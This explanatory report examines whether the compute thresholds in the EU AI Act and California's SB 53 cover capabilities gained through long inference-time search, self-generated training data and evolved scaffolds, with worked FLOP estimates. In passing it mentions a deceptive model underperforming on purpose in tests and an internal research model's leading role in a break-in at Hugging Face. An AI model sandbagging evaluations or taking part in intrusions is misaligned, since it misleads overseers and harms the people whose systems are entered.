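# Whether training-compute thresholds can govern AI capabilities gained through open-ended search

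## Training compute, inference compute and three kinds of search

A training-compute threshold legally classifies artificial intelligence models by how much computation was used to train them. Developers of models above the threshold have extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and American rules have used 10^26. But training is no longer the only large source of a model's ability. Developers can also let a finished model work on a problem for a long time, train models on material that models wrote, or evolve populations of candidate programs.

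Suppose a company trains a model using slightly less compute than the European training-compute threshold. Given one try at a hard problem, the model fails. The company then runs thousands of copies for days, has them check and build on each other's attempts, and gets a correct solution. The search changes neither the model's weights (the numbers set by training) nor its training compute. If the law counts only training compute, it therefore treats the model the same way before and after the search, although the company can now do something it could not do before.

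V4-Pro, the larger of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is already close to this imagined case. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the two models, gives enough detail to estimate that V4-Pro's main training run used about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the European threshold. On Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, V4-Pro scored 0.4% when it answered directly and 38.3% at its highest reasoning effort. DeepSeek also tried a search that used much more compute. The system drafted solutions in ordinary language, filtered them by checking its own work, and passed the rest to an agent that wrote machine-checked proofs. It scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. The match with the imagined case is inexact because the estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning that followed the main run. Including it could put the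 total over the threshold, and that later training is part of why V4-Pro can make use of long reasoning.

### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A total in FLOP measures an amount of work, not a speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the scale with the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip. One A100 running at its rated speed executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of them a week. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model's weights, and inference compute is the number used to run the finished model on a task.

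Two rules of thumb turn a model's size into FLOP, and both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token it uses each of its parameters (for this purpose, another name for the weights) in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Training adds a second pass, backwards through the network, to work out how each weight should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, which brings training to 6N per token. With D tokens of training data:

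training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × tokens processed

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. Generating one answer of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, so 4.5 billion such answers would use as much compute as the training run. For any N, inference compute matches training compute once the model has processed 6ND / 2N = 3D tokens, which is 45 trillion in this example. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that a popular service can process well over that number.

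A single search, however, may use far less compute than a training run, even if the search is huge. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, a question open for roughly 90 years. About 10,000 agents worked on it, and company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the search took about 88 hours and 130 billion output tokens. If the model had 100 billion active parameters, an illustrative number, generating those tokens would take 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of the training run in the example above. The total would be higher because the agents also read prompts, their own notes and one another's messages.

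In both rules, N should count only the parameters a model uses on each token, which in many recent models is a fraction of the total. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion, which with 33 trillion training tokens gives the 9.7 × 10^24 above. The rules also leave out the compute used by attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues studied, attention takes as much compute as the 2N term once the text's length in tokens is about twelve times the network's width. For a network as wide as V4-Pro, that would be about 86,000 tokens, and V4-Pro's highest effort setting allows 384,000. DeepSeek compresses attention to limit this compute, but in general the 2N rule undercounts most when reasoning is longest.

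### Why training compute looked like a measure of ability

Scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a model's size, data and training compute to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that, with model size and data well chosen, loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the network's depth or width hardly mattered. Training compute therefore seemed to capture most of what a regulator would want to know, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of the three correlations is tight, and they call training compute a "very crude proxy" for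 risk, though they defend it as a first filter.

A scaling law also assumes that the training method and data stay the same, but both keep improving. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with at most 16 billion active parameters. Its base version performs about as well as that of the earlier V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters. DeepSeek attributes part of the gain to better selection of training data.

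The way people use the model is a third thing the classic laws take as given, and it is easier to overlook. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a law to success on tasks instead of loss. Write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. The law is then

−log(pass@k) = E(k) + C₀(k) / C^α(k)

where C is again training compute and E, C₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. All three depend on k. Training compute predicts success only after someone has fixed the number of attempts, and a legal line in FLOP leaves that number open.

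### What makes a search open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition. A system turns out a sequence of artifacts, which may be programs, proofs, game strategies or anything else an observer can inspect. The observer studies everything up to time t and uses it to predict the artifact that will appear at a later time T. Call the expected error of that prediction ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for this observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable:

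- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Whatever the observer has seen so far, something harder to predict is on its way.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the history makes a given artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows random static fails the first test because an observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and then sees nothing new. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary new channels fails the second because the earlier channels don't help an observer predict the next one. On this account, a language model trained on a fixed body of text fails the first test as well, since an observer who has modelled the text will eventually stop finding anything new in the output. Hughes and colleagues allow an exception where a model recombines ideas in its context and the results are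 sorted by some external measure of validity. Proof checkers and scoring programs are such measures.

The definition also allows for processes that are open-ended only for a while. AdA, an agent that learned to solve a stream of tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept producing novelty for about a month of training before it levelled off. A search for one proof ends when it finds that proof. For legal purposes, a looser definition is enough, in which an open-ended search keeps producing new candidates, builds on the useful ones and has no end point fixed in advance. Nobody can tell from a model's total training compute how far such a search will get.

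### Three routes

Inference-time search spends more computation on a task without changing the model's weights. In the simplest form, a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen, which raised accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7% in one test in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate search for hard competition problems, where the model often cannot write a complete proof in one attempt. The search starts with 64 candidate proofs and checks each one 64 times. In each round, it keeps the 64 best candidates, pairs each with eight critiques from the checks, and has the model write a new proof from every pair, producing 512 new proofs. It stops after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 of its checks. With this search, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

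The same project relied on self-generated data, which is training material that a model produced itself, usually kept only if it passes a check. DeepSeek needed reliably graded proofs to train a better proof checker, but human experts grade slowly. Shao and colleagues had the model write the proofs, ran many independent checks on each one, and used further checks to confirm that the reported faults were real. They then used the resulting grades to train the next version of the checker. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely.

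In population-based search, a system keeps many candidates at once, varies them and retains the better ones. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, does this with computer programs. It stores past attempts, builds new prompts from them, and asks a language model for improved versions, which an automatic evaluator scores. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the language model stays frozen. The candidates can also be trained agents. POET, an earlier system that Hughes and colleagues discuss, evolves a set of simulated environments alongside the agents that learn in them, and occasionally moves an agent from one environment to another. Some of its agents master terrain that agents could not learn to handle by training on it directly.

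### Gains inside and outside the weights

AlphaEvolve and POET belong to the same family of methods, but a training-compute threshold applies to them differently because their gains are stored in different places. POET's gains are in its agents' weights, while AlphaEvolve's are in a store of programs, and the model that wrote them is unchanged. Gains outside the weights can be an output, such as a finished proof, or an archive that later attempts draw on. They can also be in the scaffold, which is the code, tools, prompts and memory that turn a model into an agent. Voyager, for example, is an agent that plays Minecraft by building a library of tested skills and reusing them in new combinations, without updating its weights.

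The same search can often work with or without updating the model's weights. TTT-Discover, a method from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, trains a model while it works on a single problem. It runs the open model gpt-oss-120b for 50 rounds of 512 attempts and adjusts the weights after every round, which costs about $500 per problem. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where a lower number is better, it reached 0.380876, compared with the best human result of 0.380927. Liu, Chen and colleagues then kept the model and the search framework but froze the weights (*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, 2026). Instead of updating the weights, they had the model write a running record of practical lessons and of ideas that had improved the score. This version reached 0.380862.

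Memory scored higher than weight training on all five mathematical tasks that Liu and colleagues tried. In the runs where they measured compute, which used a smaller model, memory also took 83 to 85% fewer operations. On one task it used 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP, compared with 2.9 × 10^19 for weight training. The differences in score are small, the scores for weight training come from earlier papers, and every task has a program that can grade each attempt exactly, which most real work lacks. Still, the result is evidence that a search can be valuable without changing the weights. Counting the weight updates toward a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would also have made little difference in these runs, since even weight training used roughly 340,000 times less compute than that.

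Some designs combine training and inference during the search. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) train a small model during the search to propose changes of strategy, while a much stronger frozen model carries them out. The pair improves even though the stronger model's training compute stays the same. Heim and Koessler (2024) define a "model" as the weights and source code and a "system" as everything beyond them, but they noted that no common distinction existed and that regulators would have to supply one.

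Training can also move gains from outside the weights to inside. When a model finds a proof after a long search, the proof doesn't improve the model until a developer trains on it, as happened with the machine-graded proofs used to train DeepSeek's checker. Whoever counts the new model's training compute then has to decide whether to include the compute used in the search.

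## What current laws count as training compute

If a developer trains a new model on proofs that an older model found through a long search, European rules generally count the compute used in that search toward the new model's training compute. They don't count it if the developer uses the proofs without training a model on them. This distinction comes from a recital of the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, and from guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025. No article states it explicitly. California's law sets its threshold ten times higher and defines training compute in a single sentence, which leaves more questions open about what counts.

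### The European presumption

Article 51 of the EU AI Act puts a general-purpose AI model in a stricter class, "with systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a model in this class (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

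The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Companies with a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make that model comply.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may try to show that the model falls short of this standard, but it carries the burden of proof. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission regards even good safeguards as a way to manage the model's risk, not as a reason to reclassify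 it.

A model trained with too little compute to trigger the presumption could still match the most advanced models, and under the wording of Article 51 it would then already be a systemic-risk model. In practice, its provider would have no clear way of knowing this. The Act leaves the European Commission to specify benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Without them, the Commission treats compute criteria as the only facts that oblige a company to notify it.

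EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026 but left Article 51 unchanged. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows the text as of 27 July 2026 with changes marked, and there are none. The amending regulation of 8 July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does affect who supervises scaffolds. It gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, such as systems provided by law enforcement authorities. The same office will therefore oversee a company's model and the agent the company builds around it, but building the agent still adds nothing to the model's training compute.

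### What goes into the European total

Article 51 refers only to the cumulative computation used for a model's training. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* adds that the total covers whatever a developer does before deployment that is "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". Its examples are fine-tuning, pre-training and making synthetic data. Synthetic data comes from running a model, so some inference compute belongs in the total. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself.

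An annex to the European Commission's guidelines turns this into a working rule. Providers should include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The annex counts:

- compute that directly updates the model's parameters, at any stage of training;
- compute that generates synthetic data which the public cannot access, including data that the developer throws away;
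- the training of other models, where the developer merges their weights into the new model or starts the new model from them.

It leaves out:

- compute that generates publicly accessible synthetic data;
- tests that do nothing to improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data;
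- the training of a parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning;
- repeated calculation of intermediate values to save memory.

These exclusions are examples, and the Commission expects the list to change as the technology does. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

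The rule on discarded data matters most for search. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the best ten. The same reasoning covers a search that generates thousands of candidate proofs and keeps one for training. It also covers rollouts, the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, even though producing a rollout is technically inference.

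It is less certain whether the checks count. In DeepSeek's proof search, the system checked every candidate 64 times, so checking proofs could take more compute than writing them. The general rule favours counting a check that decides what a model will learn from, because it helps to improve the model and so isn't a purely diagnostic test. However, the guidelines' wording on operations that "generate the data" doesn't cover checks, since they don't generate any. Training the checker more clearly falls outside the count, because the Commission excludes auxiliary models.

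The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public material. That makes sense for text a developer collects from the internet, but the wording also covers data that the developer generated and then published itself. For example, OpenAI has published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. If a later model learned from the proof, the compute used in the search for it would apparently not count toward that model's total. The guidelines don't address the unpublished attempts that came before a published result.

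Distillation leaves a larger gap. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It then uses the parent to generate 1 trillion tokens of private training data, which takes another 4 × 10^23. The company trains a second model, with 50 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens, including those from the parent, which takes 6 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 6.4 × 10^24, well under the European threshold, because the compute used to train the parent isn't counted. The company would have separate duties for the parent if it put the parent on the market. If it kept the parent in-house, the parent's status would depend on the rules for internal use.

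The Commission excludes exploratory experiments that help a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", which may not cover research by AI agents. If agents run the experiments, draw the conclusions and rewrite the training code, no human needs to learn anything. Read literally, the exclusion then does not apply, and the compute used in the experiments counts under the general rule. The annex gives no method for dividing that compute among the models that benefit.

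The guidelines treat training compute of 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the draft had proposed 10^22. For models without systemic risk, "training compute" means only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Providers also count the compute used to generate data when they assess whether a model has crossed the higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

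### The 30% margin and the one-third rule

A provider should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission. If not, it must track the model's compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure.

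If a provider estimates 9.7 × 10^24, the figure for the main run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the true total could therefore be between 6.8 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25. A provider can in good faith report a number below the threshold when the true total is above it. However, the margin only allows for imprecision and wouldn't excuse leaving out a whole stage such as reinforcement learning.

Providers can estimate from the model's design, using the 6 × N × D rule where it fits, or from hardware records. The hardware formula is

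C = N × L × H × U

where N here is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed achieved. At the figures in one of the Commission's examples (989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation), 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. A developer that trains and searches on the same machines has to separate the hours, because hardware records alone don't show whether an output later became training data.

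Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can neither learn nor estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a rule for exceptional cases that does not affect most fine-tuning.

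Under the one-third rule and the 10^25 FLOP threshold, a modified model can exceed the threshold without anyone having systemic-risk duties for it, if compute is the only test. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the second company used only 22% of the original compute, so it doesn't become a provider, and the first company isn't responsible for the second's work.

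The Commission could still object, because the one-third figure is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But the indicator does not capture search. A company that builds a powerful scaffold around someone else's frozen model uses no training compute, so it never approaches one third, however much compute it uses for inference.

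### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also decide to place a model in the stricter class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* sets out the procedure.

The criteria in Annex XIII, as reproduced by Prighter, begin with the number of parameters, the data and the training compute. Later criteria, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include benchmark results, autonomy, scalability and the tools a model can use. They also cover the model's reach, and a high impact is presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Several of these criteria are relevant to search, because a model that can work for days, call a proof checker and coordinate with copies of itself is more autonomous and scalable than one that answers a single question.

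The criteria in Annex XIII don't specify how much inference compute to allow when measuring a capability. V4-Pro scored far higher on the Apex mathematics problems at its highest reasoning effort than when it answered directly, and the Commission could consider either score. A provider could object that the Commission designates models, while a result from an elaborate search belongs to the whole system. But the criteria also mention tools, which are outside the model's weights too, and this weakens the objection.

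A company whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP has duties from that moment, and usually knows beforehand that they are coming. A company whose model is below the threshold has these duties only once the Commission notifies it of a designation, by which time the model may have been in use for months. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Under the AI Act Service Desk's text, the Commission can also update Annex XIII by delegated act, and it could use that power to specify an inference budget for tests without revising the whole Act.

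The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold in the same way. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as example reasons. Longer search isn't mentioned, but the list isn't exhaustive.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models (trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) "trained using" more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one model's training into stages.

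The law covers a developer from the start of training if it intends to train a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish information about a model when releasing it and report critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A company whose models are all below the threshold isn't covered, whatever its revenue.

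SB 53 treats a company that modifies another's model differently from the European rule. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person itself has used or intends to use. In Europe, a company that used 1.1 × 10^25 operations to modify another's 3 × 10^25 model would become the provider of the modified model, because it used more than one third of the original compute. In California it would not be a frontier developer, whether or not the original compute counted, because the total is less than half the threshold. If the original model had taken 10^26 operations, the total would exceed the threshold, but the modifier's own use would still be far too small to make it a frontier developer.

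The definitions are open to change. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires California's Department of Technology to review, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still reflect technological developments. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's threshold by delegated act.

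The review must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A training-compute threshold suits these criteria. A definition based on the best result from open-ended search would do badly on all three, because nobody knows that result before the search and outsiders may not know that the search took place. But the department's recommendations must target models that are actually at the frontier, and search can make those a different group from the models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

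New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 treated distillation differently from the EU. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from them at a cost above $5 million, regardless of how much compute the smaller model itself used. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law, so the June text shows one way to regulate distillation but isn't a guide to the final law.

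President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used the 10^26 threshold, requiring companies to report on models above it and setting a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new federal definition could still affect California, whose Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any such definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

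### Four searches under two laws

The table applies the European and Californian texts to four cases. The European quotations come from Article 51 and the European Commission's guidelines, and the Californian ones from SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Where the texts don't settle a case, the classification is an interpretation.

| Case | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen model run with a long search | Not counted. The search is not computation "used for its training". | Not counted. The threshold applies to compute a model was "trained using". |
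| A model retrained on its own filtered outputs | Counted, "including discarded data". Generation is not counted if the data are "publicly accessible". | Retraining: counted, as "subsequent fine-tuning". Generating the data beforehand: unclear. |
| An evolved scaffold around a frozen model | Not counted. The total is "compute used to train the model". | Unclear. The scaffold would have to be one of the "other material modifications". |
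| A population of trained models, of which one is kept | Kept model: counted. Discarded models: unclear, depending on whether they "contributed" to its capabilities. | Kept model: counted, as the "original training run". Discarded models: unclear. |

Search compute most clearly falls outside training compute when the model is frozen, meaning that the search leaves its weights unchanged. The Commission's general rule could seem to include such a search, because the rule covers all compute that contributes to capabilities, and a long search does contribute to what the company can do. But the Commission wrote the rule to explain how much compute went into training a model, and this search doesn't train the model. Counting it would also make the total depend on every customer's use, which a provider couldn't estimate before training.

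Under California's law, whether the compute used to generate a model's own training data counts may depend on how the developer organises the work. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts and learns from them in one process, so "computing for" reinforcement learning naturally includes both. If the developer instead generates and filters the attempts first and fine-tunes on them later, the statute mentions only the fine-tuning. A court could treat the earlier stage as part of the fine-tuning, but California's text, unlike Europe's, does not expressly refer to synthetic data. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of compute on the same outputs and report different totals.

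A scaffold falls outside the European total because the Act separates models from systems. Under recital 97, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components to become systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). An evolved set of prompts and tools is such a component. California separates the two less clearly, since SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system". A developer could still argue that changing the tools does not modify the foundation model itself. That is probably the better reading, because SB 53 lists "other material modifications" alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which both change weights.

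The choice of what to count changes the total most when a developer trains a population of models. Suppose a developer trains 20 models from scratch with 10^24 FLOP each, compares them automatically and releases the best. The total is 10^24 FLOP if only the released model counts, and 2 × 10^25, twice the European threshold, if all 20 do. The discarded models resemble discarded data, which counts because the developer had to generate all of it to find the part worth keeping. They also resemble exploratory research, which doesn't count if it helps only through what researchers learn from it. Researchers learn nothing from an automatic selection, so the comparison with discarded data seems closer. But the Commission's example concerns samples that a single model might learn from, not rival models, so a provider could reasonably defend the lower total.

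The guidelines are clearer when the selected model inherits weights. If it starts from an earlier model's weights, or the developer merges several members of the population into it, the guidelines count the compute used to train those ancestors. Only the branches that contributed no weights remain in doubt. A method that merges models can therefore have a much larger counted total than one that trains separate candidates and picks the best, even if both use the same amount of compute.

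### What "before deployment" changes

The Act defines "placing on the market" but not "deployment", the word used in recital 111. If deployment means release to customers, all internal work before release happens before deployment, including a long search with finished weights. If it means any real use, a company deploys its model as soon as its own staff use it. Under either definition, a search that only solves a problem doesn't count, because it doesn't enhance "the capabilities of the model". If the company later trains on the results, the guidelines count the search because it produced private training data, and they contain no exception for data from internal use.

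The timing matters more for whether the Act applies at all. The Act covers providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, as the amended Article 2 shows in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's guidelines treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that uses an unreleased model to write the code of a product sold in Europe may well meet that description, while one that uses it only for mathematical research may not.

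Recital 97 has an exemption for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that systemic-risk models cannot use it. The compute total therefore matters even for a model without customers, because a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk and loses the exemption. A company that searches internally with a model below that threshold can rely on the exemption unless the Commission designates the model or shows that it has high-impact capabilities.

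Lawyers disagree about how far the EU AI Act covers models used only in-house. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds four ways to read Article 2 as covering internally deployed models and systems, and tests them against objections, in particular the Act's exception for scientific research and development. A company running a long internal search would have good reason to call it research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume an in-house model is out of scope. Andrš raises the question because an internal OpenAI research model had a leading role in the July break-in at the software platform Hugging Face.

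Read strictly, recital 111 stops the count at deployment, so a provider could release a model early and do much of its training afterwards without that training being counted. In its guidelines, the European Commission prevents this by treating everything the provider does after the main training run begins as part of one model's lifecycle, and it tells providers to track cumulative compute throughout. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, with 2 × 10^23 FLOP of further reinforcement learning each month, would cross the European threshold in the sixth month. The recital and the guidelines are compatible if each update counts as training done before the updated version is deployed.

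Ordinary use can also produce training data. Suppose a provider saves its model's answers to customers and later trains on the best of them. Under the guidelines' wording, the compute that generated this private data counts toward the total, including the compute used for answers the provider discarded. But recital 111 covers activities "intended" to enhance capabilities, and the answers were generated to serve customers, so a provider could argue that only data generated for training should count. If the Commission rejected that argument, part of a popular service's inference compute would become training compute after the fact.

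In California's SB 53, the phrase "any subsequent" in the definition of a frontier model covers modifications before and after release, without a time limit. The definition doesn't use the word "deployment". SB 53 defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so an internal search isn't deployment. Large frontier developers must still address catastrophic risk from internal use in their frameworks and send the state summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. Those duties can apply to a long search with a frozen model, but only if its developer has already used more than 10^26 operations in training.

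## The case for training compute as a first filter

Under both laws, a developer's duties depend mainly on training compute, which stays the same however long a finished model searches. Defenders of training-compute thresholds accept that it is a poor measure of danger. They argue that regulators need a quick way to decide which models to examine closely, and that other measures would work less well. Heim and Koessler made this argument in detail in 2024, crediting training compute with six useful properties.

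### Cheap, early and hard to evade

They argue that training compute loosely tracks risk, and they consider this its most important and most controversial property. A capability test comes closer to measuring what regulators care about, but training compute is easy to calculate, and developers know it roughly in advance because reserving tens of thousands of chips takes planning. A law can therefore require precautions during the run itself, such as protecting the weights from theft. A cloud provider can also confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design.

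Training compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. They assume an optimistic price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 and leave out the cost of staff and earlier experiments. Most university groups and small companies would therefore fall below a threshold at either level and need no special exemption. This protection weakens as chips improve. If computing per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the rate they cite, the $7 million run would cost $3.5 million 2.1 years later, and more developers could afford to cross the threshold.

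Search poses the greatest challenge to the remaining property, resistance to evasion. A developer can make a model score badly on a particular benchmark without weakening it much, but with a given architecture and training method, using less compute produces a weaker model. However, a developer that stays under the threshold and uses the saved compute for search may get an equally strong system from that weaker model. Heim and Koessler regard better algorithms as ordinary progress, not evasion, and longer search could count as ordinary progress too, but the gap in coverage is the same whatever the developer's motive.

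### Selecting models and then testing them

Heim and Koessler support the threshold only as a way to select models for closer examination. It doesn't show whether a model is dangerous or safe. They propose basing more demanding requirements on more accurate measures. Training compute is a crude measure, so it should trigger notification, testing and risk assessment. The test results should then determine which lasting safeguards a developer needs. A few precautions can start at the threshold, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary.

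Other fields already use simple measures as first filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site in depth. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a cutoff of 45 million monthly users to identify the largest online platforms. Heim and Koessler want most AI rules to ignore training compute, because a hiring tool can discriminate, and a model can infringe copyright, at any size.

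Supporters of training compute as a first filter give several reasons for not starting with capability tests. A developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Once it exists, small changes in a prompt can alter the result, and a failed attempt doesn't prove the model lacks the ability. A company could also pick convenient tests, or a deceptive model could underperform on purpose.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats the threshold as a trigger for scrutiny, and argues for scrutinizing the largest models most because new abilities can appear abruptly as training compute grows. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. If a dangerous ability can appear this way, the harmlessness of last year's models is weak evidence that this year's are harmless.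 Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The article's response is that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, as with a calculation that is either right or wrong.

In 2024, after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had questioned regulating AI by compute, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended the approach on grounds of cost. The essay is about "anticipated" risks, meaning abilities that no model has yet but the next generation might, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. It suggests setting a threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the amount expected for GPT-5, testing every model above it, and raising the threshold if the tests find nothing dangerous. It argues that testing every new model regardless of compute would mean thousands of evaluations with predictable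 results, which start-ups couldn't afford. Transformer concedes that testing every model might catch some dangerous ones that a compute threshold would miss.

### Measuring and moving the European threshold

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes how to apply the filter in practice. Heim is a co-author, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study without adopting its views. The study recommends using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not every model with a particular ability. Erben, Negele and colleagues consider 10^25 FLOP too low for that purpose because it captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year.

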